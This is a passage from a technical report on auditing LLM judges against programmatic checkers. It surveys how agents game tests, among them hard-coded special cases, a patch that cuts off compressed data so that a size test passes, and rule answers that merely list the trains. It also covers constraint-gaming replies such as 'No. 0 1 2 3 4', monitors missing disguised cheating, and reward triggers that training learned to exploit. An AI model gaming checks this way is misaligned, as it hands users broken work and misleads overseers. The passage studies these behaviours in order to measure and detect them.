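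The agreement formula shows how much the choice of configuration can matter. The judge from the earlier examples accepts 95% of correct work and rejects 90% of wrong work. This example assumes that 60% of the answers are correct and that judge and checker err independently. For the string normaliser and Math-Verify, *b* comes from Xin's rejection rates and *a* is set to zero. For the cascade, the example assumes that all answers are large whole numbers it can parse and that a fifth of the wrong ones fall within its tolerance, so *a* is 20% and *b* is zero.

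| Compared with | Measured accuracy | Correct answers the judge seems to reject | Wrong answers it seems to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| the truth | 93.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| string normaliser | 90.4% | 5.0% | 15.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 82.1% | 5.0% | 29.7% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 68.1% | 5.0% | 44.8% |
| cascade | 86.6% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

The same judge looks far too lenient when audited against Math-Verify and too strict when audited against the cascade. Most policies vary their formatting less than Xin's rewrites do, so the differences between configurations would probably be smaller in practice.

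Differences between subjects can be just as large, even with a single configuration and ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues' figures for Math-Verify give a *b* of about 7% in mathematics and 53% in general science. If the checker never accepted a wrong answer, the same judge would appear to accept 18% of wrong answers in mathematics and 48% in general science.

Xin recommends that researchers report the checker's name, version, extraction settings and runtime. In an audit that tracks a training run, these also need to stay fixed. If a software update switched Math-Verify from its LaTeX setting to its plain one halfway through, agreement in this example would fall by 14 points, which could be mistaken for the start of reward hacking. A team that had saved the earlier responses could trace the drop to the checker by rescoring them with the new configuration and seeing the same change.

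## Models that pass the check without doing the task

Most of the false accepts described so far are accidents, in which the agent misses a case that the tests don't cover and a wrong patch passes. But an agent can also look for a way to pass without doing the task, and then false accepts no longer depend on which mistakes it happens to make.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the DeepSWE benchmark. One task is to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. The patch works when the new values come from a separate list, as they do in every test. Through an oversight, it fails when a list receives its own elements in reverse order, because it overwrites some of them before reading them. Another task involves compressed snapshots, and a test checks that one is smaller than another. If the one that should be smaller comes out too large,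 the patch cuts off the end of the compressed data, with a comment in the code about forcing it to be smaller. The test passes, but the result is no longer a valid compressed file.

Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models (34.4%) violated a requirement of their task. This figure includes oversights as well as tricks, so it does not measure how often models gamed the check.

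The best-known trick is special-casing, or writing code that returns the expected output for the tested inputs without solving the problem. The snapshot patch instead satisfies a proxy, a property the checker measures in place of what the task requires. An agent with enough access can also change the check itself.

### Tests that contradict the task

On an ordinary task, someone has to decide whether code that passes is a solution, an oversight or a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this judgment by altering the tests so that they contradict the written specification. One version of each task changes a single expected value, so that a test requires 3, for example, when the right count is 2. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that the same call has to give two different results. Correct code fails in both versions, so any pass means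 that the agent departed from the specification.

Zhong and colleagues built 103 such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the developers' own patch failed the altered tests. Agents could read the tests and submit several times. Under the strict instructions, agents were supposed to follow the specification and, if a test was wrong, stop and explain why.

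GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. The next table gives the rates on tasks with contradictory tests. Its last column gives the rates when agents could also end the run by asking for human help.

| Model and tasks | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with the option to ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
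| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench | not given | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% | much smaller effect |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% | not given |
| o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% | not given |

The instructions therefore had a very large effect on the contest problems and a much smaller one on whole projects. Access to the tests also mattered. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also lost some of their legitimate success on the original benchmark. Read-only access restored that success, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

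A team can prevent most special-casing by hiding an audit's tests from the policy. This works less well against optimizing for a proxy, because what the checker will measure is often predictable from the task.

These rates measure what agents do when they can't pass honestly, so they are weak evidence of what agents do on ordinary tasks. An agent can also pass illegitimately without trying to deceive anyone. It may conclude that the test describes what the user wants and the specification is out of date. Real benchmarks sometimes contain this conflict between test and specification by mistake, as in the OpenLibrary task whose hidden test contradicts its instructions.

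### Ordinary tasks and newer models

The best evidence that gaming can be rare comes from *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026). The researchers ran five recent models on 100 contest problems in each of four programming languages. The models could see every test, and the prompt called them "the only tests I care about". In 2,000 runs, the researchers found two hard-coded solutions. GPT-5.5 wrote both, for the same problem. It had worked out a nearly correct rule, found that one test contradicted it, and added an exception for that test.

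The researchers inspected only the solutions that a language model flagged as suspicious, so they may have missed some cases. Even if the model caught fewer than half, the best estimate would be about five in 2,000. The two cases they found resemble the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, since the agent faced a test that its own solution could not satisfy. On the other problems, an agent that could find the right rule had no need to special-case.

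Other studies of recent models find more gaming, in settings that give more opportunity for it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts, in which exploit rates ranged from zero to 22.3%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, across coding and other tasks, all the frontier models it tested exploited some specifications. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of such exploits.

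Developers have also begun to publish measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on impossible coding problems with no instruction against hacking, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of the time. With an instruction against it, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

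OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 19.5% of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reward hacking was among the categories that declined, but the percentages also cover many other kinds of misbehaviour, such as overstating success.

Newer models seem to game checks less than older ones, at least in their developers' own tests. But a team can't assume a gaming rate for its own audit, because the same model's rate can drop from 92% to 1% when the instructions change.

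### A list of trains instead of a rule

Checkers outside coding have similar gaps. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a logic benchmark about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model is given a description of each train's cars and the train's direction, east or west. It has to find a rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car.

The checker applies the model's answer to the trains and tests whether every eastbound train, and no westbound train, comes out as eastbound. An answer that merely lists the trains also passes:

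| The answer | On the original trains | After renaming the trains and cars |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | passes | passes |
| Train 0 goes east | passes | fails |

The last column is Helff and colleagues' detection method. They rename every train and car but leave colours and other attributes unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but an answer that depends on particular names fails. The method doesn't require judging the model's intentions or seeing its reasoning.

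GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained with checkers as the reward, never produced such a list. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained that way, regularly produced one. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 such answers on the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 on the ten harder ones. Gupta and Joshi reported that one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

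*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite pattern, with agents gaming the altered version of a task more often when the original was easy. This may be because the altered tasks can't be solved however skilled the agent is, and an agent has to understand a complicated project even to get around its tests. A hard logic problem does have an honest solution, but listing the trains takes no more insight than it does on an easy problem.

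### Exactly five numbers

Instruction-following benchmarks often add a constraint to a request, such as a word limit or a required keyword, because a program can check the constraint. The program does not check whether the response answers the request.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the model received only a request, it wrote a substantial explanation, which three language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checker gave it full marks, although the judges' rating fell to 2.00.

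The same thing happened on a larger scale when they trained five small model configurations with the constraint checker as the reward. On average, the share of constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The constraints themselves can't explain the fall, because they were in the prompts before and after training. Among responses that had failed the checker before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points.

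Language models supplied all these quality ratings, so the measured size of the drop depends on how reliable those models are. But a judge doesn't have to be very good to recognize that five digits don't explain anything.

### What judges notice

Special-casing is harder to recognise in a large project than in a contest problem. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 records of agents that had passed impossible tasks, and asked whether the agents had cheated. The models caught 86–89% of the cases on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

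Many of the cases the monitors missed looked like ordinary engineering. In one task, the agent had to make Django's MySQL code use the current names of two settings instead of the old ones. The altered test required the old name to take priority if a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it was preserving backward compatibility. Opus 4, as the monitor, accepted the explanation because the code supported both names, but missed that prioritizing the old name defeated the task's purpose.

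On the logic benchmark, GPT-5 also sometimes wrote answers in the form of a general rule, with a variable for the train, whose conditions merely named the individual cars. A judge that looks for the form of a rule would find it, but renaming the cars shows that the answer isn't general.

In some environments it is unclear what counts as gaming. Anthropic reports this problem with its computer-use tasks, some of which opened on a login screen without supplying the password. Training rewarded the model for guessing one. A judge that has only the record of the attempt may not be able to tell whether the task's author would consider the guess initiative or a violation.

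Seeing the model's reasoning helps, but this may not last. The monitor in the OpenAI simulation read the models' private reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so flags could have declined partly because the monitor could no longer see some of the evidence. A judge in an ordinary audit often has only the model's actions and final answer.

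All these monitors also had instructions to look for misconduct. A judge with a general quality rubric might catch fewer cases, particularly if the rubric gives credit for passing tests.

### The audit prefers the judge that misses more

On an impossible task, the checker passes every successful trick, so a judge agrees with it only by missing the trick. If Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 served as judges and rejected every attempt that they recognised as cheating, their agreement with the checker on the SWE-bench records would be:

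| Judge | Tricks it catches | Agreement with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42–50% | 50–58% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57–65% | 35–43% |

The audit records Opus 4's additional catches as false rejects and ranks it about 15 points below Sonnet 4.

The effect on the overall score depends on how common the tricks are. If they make up 5% of the audit attempts and the two judges are otherwise equal, Opus 4 loses less than one point, which is too small to detect in an audit of 200 attempts. At 40% it loses six points, and a team that chooses its judge by agreement would then probably choose the one that is easier to fool.

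An audit that used the constraint checker as a proxy would also mark a judge wrong for rejecting DeepSeek's five numbers and right for accepting them based only on their count.

The earlier examples of false alarm and hidden decay show how far agreement can then move in the wrong direction during training. Whether a team gets a false alarm or hidden decay depends on whether its judge detects the tricks its policy uses.

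### Why more attempts do not average the errors out

Checker mistakes that come from gaming tend to occur on the same tasks, because every attempt at a task can exploit the same gap in its tests. Both hard-coded solutions in the 2,000 runs were for one problem. A larger sample may therefore not give a stable estimate of agreement, as it would if the mistakes were scattered at random.

Yao and colleagues use this pattern to save money. They audit a random sample of attempts in depth, then run any test that exposes a fault on all the other attempts at that task. On three benchmarks, this method found 72.4% of the faulty attempts that a full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

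Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of how strongly a checker's failures cluster. Across eight attempts at the same problem, the intraclass correlation was 0.53. A value of 0 would mean that failures on the same problem were no more alike than failures on different ones, and a value of 1 that the checker failed on all eight attempts or on none. (Some of the correlation may simply reflect the difficulty of the problem.) For *k* attempts per task and a correlation of *r*, the usual formula for the effective number of independent attempts is

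*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose an audit has 200 attempts, eight at each of 25 tasks, and disagreements between judge and checker cluster this strongly. The 200 attempts are then worth only about 42 independent ones. At 85% agreement, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points instead of 2.5. Adding 25 new tasks would reduce it considerably, while another eight attempts at each existing task would barely change it.

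Using new tasks does not remove the clustering by policy. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, OpenAI's models special-cased most of the time, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly used other methods. A judge that recognises special-casing but not those other methods would disagree with the checker more often when grading OpenAI's models. In a training run, all attempts at a given stage come from one policy, and reinforcement learning can spread a successful habit across many tasks.

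The policy's behavior can also change without further training. On the train problems, GPT-5-mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. If a team raised its policy's reasoning effort between two audits, agreement between the judge and the checker could change even though the judge, the checker and the tasks stayed the same.

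## Judges scored first against programmatic labels and then against people

The distortions described so far are largely inferred from arithmetic, because researchers seldom score the same judge against both a program and people, and many studies use only a program. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges, with 64,824 verdicts per configuration, and defined accuracy as agreement with an answer matcher. The best judge reached 89.55% and the runner-up 89.51%. The standard error is only about 0.12 percentage points, but these scores can't show how much of the roughly 10% disagreement comes from the judges' errors and how much from the matcher's.

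A few studies do have a second reference. The most informative of them concerns agents that use websites.

### Rules and experts on the same web tasks

WebArena gives agents tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a map and other sites. Each task has its own rule for success, which may compare the agent's answer with an expected string or inspect the page where the agent stopped. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared language-model judges with the official checkers of several benchmarks and found agreement between 74.4% and 92.9%. On WebArena, the best of their four judges agreed with the rules on 80.6% of a GPT-4 agent's attempts.

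That figure doesn't show whether the judge or the rules were wrong on the other 19.4%. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) uses expert labels to separate judge errors from rule errors. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from 1,302 attempts by four agents on five benchmarks, including WebArena, and marked each attempt as successful or not. Lù and colleagues then scored both the official rules and 12 judges against these labels.

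The rules had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so they marked almost half of the successful attempts as failures. A judge built on GPT-4o had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. These percentages and the published success rates for each agent and benchmark are enough to work out the underlying counts. The test set has 1,106 attempts, of which the experts marked 295 as successful and 811 as failures.

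| | Attempts accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 197 | 130 of 295 (44.1%) | 32 of 811 (3.9%) | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o judge | 351 | 50 of 295 (16.9%) | 106 of 811 (13.1%) | 85.9% |

Overall, the judge and the rules were about equally accurate. The half-point difference means little because the experts' labels are also imperfect. When a second expert relabelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them.

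But the rules erred by rejecting correct answers, while the judge more often erred by accepting the agent's false claims. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the rule failed the answer because it allowed only the park's name. In another task, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In a third, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a shop page but described it as the item in the second row, and the judge repeated the description.

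Lù and colleagues care most about precision for training because each false accept teaches the agent to repeat a failure. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, and the rules were clearly more precise. But an audit also has to identify the successes that the judge correctly accepted, and the rules are very poor at that.

### What a rules-only audit would have reported

Suppose a team had audited the GPT-4o judge with the rules alone. The precision and recall figures don't show how often the judge and the rules were wrong on the same attempt, so the third column below is calculated as if their errors were independent, and the last column gives the full range that the counts allow.

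| The GPT-4o judge | Against the experts | Against the rules, independent errors | Against the rules, any overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85.9% | 76.0% | 71.2–86.1% |
| Precision | 69.8% | 40.2% | 32.8–56.1% |
| Share of failures it accepts | 13.1% | 23.1% | 16.9–26.0% |
| Share of successes it rejects | 16.9% | 28.3% | 0–41.6% |

The audit would make the judge look too lenient, however much the attempts it accepted overlapped with those the rules passed. The judge accepted 351 attempts and the rules passed only 197, so the audit would count at least 154 false accepts, while the experts found 106. If the errors were independent, it would count about 210, including about 108 attempts that the experts had marked as successful. If a team responded by making the rubric stricter, its judge might start to reject the sentence about Acadia National Park.

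A judge that rejected every attempt would agree with the rules 82.2% of the time, more than the GPT-4o judge's 76.0%, but with the experts only 73.3% of the time. Scoring by the Matthews correlation coefficient would give that judge zero, but the GPT-4o judge would still score lower against the rules (0.40) than against the experts (0.66).

As a first guess, it seems reasonable to treat the rule's errors and the judge's errors as independent, because the rule fails answers over their wording and the judge errs by trusting the agent's account. On ambiguous tasks, the two may well err on the same attempts more often, which would raise agreement towards 86.1%.

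The size of the distortion also depends on the benchmark. The rules marked only 3 of 37 successful attempts as failures on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, but 55 of 119 on WebArena and 32 of 52 on WorkArena++, which combines WorkArena's tasks into longer ones. If a team switched benchmarks halfway through training, its judge's apparent leniency could change a lot for that reason alone.

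### A false sign of favouritism

The rules also misjudged some agents more than others. Overall success rates, according to each reference, were:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Llama 3.3 cannot read images, so it did not attempt the visual tasks. The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while the rules scored it three points below. Lù and colleagues point out that the rules understate success by very different amounts for different agents, which can reverse a ranking.

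It can also lead an audit to the wrong conclusion about bias. The judge and one of the agents both run on GPT-4o, so a team would naturally check whether the judge favours its own model. It appears to when measured against the rules, overstating the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 19.0 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 12.2. But when the experts' labels are used instead, the overstatement is 4.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. The apparent favouritism arises because the rules marked an unusually large share of the GPT-4o agent's successes as failures.

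On WebArena alone, the rules and the judge both wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, and the judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. Someone who compared only the rankings of these two agents would take the judge's result as confirmation of the rules, although their success rates differ by more than 20 points for each agent.

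### Benchmarks made of one pass and one failure

Benchmarks for judges often ask which of two answers is better, and some take the label from a checker. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, graded the answers automatically, and kept the questions on which it had both passed and failed. They then paired a passing answer with a failing one, and the judge had to pick the one that had passed. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge could not rely on differences in style. The main set has 350 pairs, 42 of them in coding.

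*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 1,055 programming-contest problems and produced 5,352 pairs. In the parts on writing and repairing code, a program is "good" if it passes every test and "bad" if it fails any. In a third part, the judge chooses between two proposed test cases, and the label depends on whether each one has the output the dataset expects.

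A mistake by the checker affects a pair differently from a single answer:

| The answer that passed | The answer that failed | The label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | arbitrary |
| correct | correct | arbitrary |
| wrong | correct | reversed |

When a label is arbitrary, a judge that has to choose between the two answers will match it half of the time on average, however good the judge is. CodeJudgeBench presents each pair in both orders and averages the results, which leaves the expected score at 50%. JudgeBench also uses both orders but counts a repeated tie, or a choice that changes with the order, as an error. A judge that correctly rated two answers as equally good would therefore score close to zero on such pairs.

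Let *v* be the share of passing answers that are wrong and *u* the share of failing answers that are correct. If these errors occur independently within a pair and the judge must pick one answer, a perfect judge scores 1 − (*u* + *v*)/2. For the checker in the thousand-task example, *v* is 12.3% and *u* is 8.6%, so it would score 89.6%.

Keeping only questions with mixed results can increase the share of wrong labels, because a checker's mistake can itself make the results mixed. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 mathematics questions and solves the other 50 half of the time. It answers each question eight times, and the matcher randomly rejects 5% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. An easy question enters the benchmark if the matcher rejects at least one of its eight correct answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That adds about 17 easy questions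 to the roughly 50 hard ones. A quarter of the pairs would then consist of two correct answers, even though the matcher rejects only 5% of correct answers.

Tan and colleagues found that some correct responses had failed the automatic check because of small formatting errors. Judges could have picked out the badly formatted answer without checking the reasoning. To prevent this, they had GPT-4o mini grade the answers again, regardless of format, and discarded every response on which it disagreed with the automatic check. They inspected the discarded cases and found that formatting had caused the disagreements. The filter can't remove an answer that both GPT-4o mini and the automatic check misjudge.

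### People settle the disputes

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 matched the label 93.1% of the time and JEV 78.6%. To find out whether faulty labels had exaggerated this gap, the team rechecked JudgeBench's labels with a human adjudicator.

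The team selected all 163 items, out of 990 in three benchmarks, on which at least one of the two judges had contradicted the label, plus 20 controls from the same benchmarks on which both had matched it. A team member decided each item afresh, without seeing the label or either judge's verdict, and could look things up, use a calculator and run code. For pairs, the options included "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "cannot determine".

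JudgeBench supplied 69 of the items on which exactly one judge had matched the label. Adjudication favored GPT-6 on 57 of these and JEV on one, and was inconclusive on 11, so most of the gap between the judges was real. In all nine coding disputes, adjudication favored GPT-6, which had also matched the label, so the tests had identified the better program in all nine.

Another result in Tan and colleagues' tables supports the coding labels. In all 42 coding pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, picked the program that had passed the tests. If several labels had been arbitrary or reversed, a judge that never saw the tests would probably not have matched them all, unless its errors matched those in the tests. These are self-contained contest problems with precise specifications, so the result is no reason to trust the tests in SWE-bench.

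The labels held up less well where GPT-6 had contradicted them. Combining the disputed pairs with the 15 that both judges missed gives the outcome for every JudgeBench pair that counted against each judge:

| Outcome of the adjudication | GPT-6's 24 measured errors | JEV's 75 measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| The label was right | 5 | 60 |
| The judge was right | 2 | 1 |
| No clear decision | 17 | 14 |

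Four-fifths of JEV's measured errors were real, compared with about one-fifth of GPT-6's. The same labels can thus be good enough to identify a weak judge but of little use for measuring a strong judge's remaining mistakes. As judges improve, they make fewer real errors, but the doubtful labels stay in the benchmark and account for a larger share of the measured errors.

Of the 15 pairs that both judges missed, the adjudication confirmed the label on four, supported the judges' choice on one and left ten undecided. Six of the ten had two acceptable answers, as happens when a checker rejects a correct answer, and two had no acceptable answer, as happens when a checker accepts a wrong one. The last two could not be determined.

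A label can be right even when two good judges reject it. The label was wrong in only one of these 15 pairs, but in 24 of the 26 shared misses in HaluEval. HaluEval, whose labels do not come from a program, supplies a correct and a "hallucinated" answer to each question, and the judge decides whether the evidence supports the answer it receives. In 23 of the 24 cases, the evidence supported an answer that the dataset called hallucinated. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the study, correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead of JEV.

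The adjudication also has weaknesses. The protocol called for two people, but only one labelled the items, and that person knew the purpose of the study. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, made the second pass. The person and the model disagreed on 39 items, 15 of them in JudgeBench, and one of the paper's authors settled these after seeing the overall results so far. Blinding protects against favouring a particular judge, but not against one person misunderstanding a hard physics question.

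The study also examined only seven of the 266 JudgeBench pairs on which both judges had matched the label, using them as controls. The adjudicated labels agreed with the benchmark on five and were indecisive on the other two. With no reversed labels among the seven, the 95% upper bound on the share of reversed labels in the 266 is 35%. A rate that high is unlikely, but any mistake that both judges shared with the checker would be among those pairs, and the adjudication would almost certainly have missed it.

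### Screening the tests before scoring the judge

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, dealt with bad tests before they scored any judge. They used CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions, each with a description, a reference solution and a test suite. Because they knew that weak tests would penalise a judge for rejecting wrong code, they ran some simple checks on every problem:

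| Reason for exclusion | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails its own tests | 20 | 39 |
| A function with an empty body passes | 9 | 0 |
| A function that only returns a fixed value, such as zero, passes | 17 | 1 |
| Problems left | 184 | 190 |

The screen removed 86 of the 460 problems, almost a fifth, and all 86 had obvious defects. It didn't require a language model or a reviewer's opinion about the code.

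However, a test suite can pass these checks and still give wrong results. A function that always returns zero is about the easiest wrong solution to detect, so a suite that rejects it may still accept code with a subtler fault, such as the running maximum that starts at zero. A suite that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions, as the pylint tests did when the agent's function had a different name.

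On the 374 remaining problems, eight language models judged the reference solutions and one another's code. GPT-4-turbo did best but still performed poorly. In Java, it accepted 72% of the functions that passed the tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python, it accepted 46% of those that passed and 35% of those that failed. Its agreement with the test results beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

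The original developers wrote the reference solutions for real projects, so the evidence that these solutions are correct does not come from the tests alone. GPT-4-turbo rejected about 47% of the Java reference solutions. Weak tests are unlikely to explain so many rejections, so most of them were probably the judge's errors.

Crupi and colleagues also made labels by editing code. They took 332 functions that had passed the tests and that both GPT models had accepted, and produced two new versions of each, one with an injected bug and one rewritten without changing what it did. Both models rejected at least 88% of the versions with bugs, which looks far better than accepting half of the failing Java functions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, so some of its apparent skill at finding bugs was a tendency to reverse its verdict when the code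 changed.

Finally, the researchers read a sample of the disagreements between the judges and the tests, 15 false accepts and 15 false rejects for each of the eight judges. In 37% of the false accepts, the judge had missed a fault. In another 32%, it lacked information about other code that the solution needed to use. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, and the researchers did not count these as real failures by the judge. If that share also held for GPT-4-turbo in Java, leaving out the ambiguous cases would lower its false-accept rate from 50% to about 42%. It would still be a poor judge, but ambiguous descriptions in the benchmark would account for about a sixth of its false-accept rate.

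The most common cause of false rejects was that the judge criticized code that wasn't there or said the function failed requirements that it met. In a few cases, the judge was right that the function was wrong, and CoderEval's tests had passed it even after the screening.

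## Reinforcement learning under a faulty checker

The comparisons with people used fixed sets of attempts, so each gave a single error rate for its checker. During training, that rate can change even if the tests stay the same, because the policy stops making some mistakes and starts making others.

Reward can also push the error rate in one direction. If the checker supplies the reward, training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, right or wrong. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, distinguishes candidates produced without access to a score, where errors tend to average out, from candidates found by searching for inputs that the score gets wrong. An audit falls between the two because the policy searches for work that fools the judge, and that work may or may not also fool the checker.

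### Random errors and the signal factor

Much of the theory assumes that the checker's errors are random, so its false-accept rate *a* and false-reject rate *b* do not vary with other features of the work. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the consequences of this assumption for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. It then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

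A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong one with probability *a*. The average difference between them is the signal factor,

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Subtracting the mean leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into *J*/σ. If *p* is the share of attempts that are correct and η the learning rate, accuracy changes at the rate

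d*p*/d*t* = η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

- If *J* is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. A smaller *J* makes this slower, and at 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.
- If *J* is zero, correct and wrong attempts earn the same on average, and accuracy drifts without direction.
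- If *J* is negative, wrong attempts earn more, and accuracy falls towards zero.

By this standard, even poor checkers are good enough. The checker in the thousand-task example has a *J* of 0.75. The official rules for web tasks, which marked 44% of successful attempts as failures, have a *J* of 0.52.

When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the reward for a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But real training runs end while the errors still affect the result. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a *J* of 0.3, their model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. They also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

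The signal factor matters for an audit too. If judge and checker err independently, the covariance between their verdicts is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* + *c* − 1)(1 − *a* − *b*).

The third factor measures how well the judge tells correct work from wrong work, and the last measures the same for the checker. Because the two are multiplied, the same percentage drop in either lowers the covariance by the same amount.

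### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers' errors usually depend on what the work contains. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such systematic errors with random ones. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can check perfectly, and planted errors in the program. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model began at 20.6% accuracy and ended as follows:

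| Planted error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors did little damage. The systematic false rejects also did little damage, because the policy learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a checker that failed every answer written in English only delayed learning. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese and then improved.

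The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did the sum, usually correctly. Once almost every response contained the word, all the attempts in a group earned the same reward, which left no signal for further learning. With "python", the policy wrote something that looked like code and made up the code's output instead of calculating the answer.

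Nobody could have predicted this collapse from the signal factor. The "python" checker never failed a correct answer, so *b* was zero and *J*, which was 1 − *a*, could not be negative. But *J* averages over all wrong answers. The checker always rewarded code-like responses, but it rewarded ordinary working only when the answer was right, about a fifth of the time at the start. Training therefore favoured code-like responses even though they were nearly always wrong.

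Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is positive if responses containing the trigger are more often correct than the policy's other responses to the same questions, and negative if they are less often correct. They trained a separate policy for each of many three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
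|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

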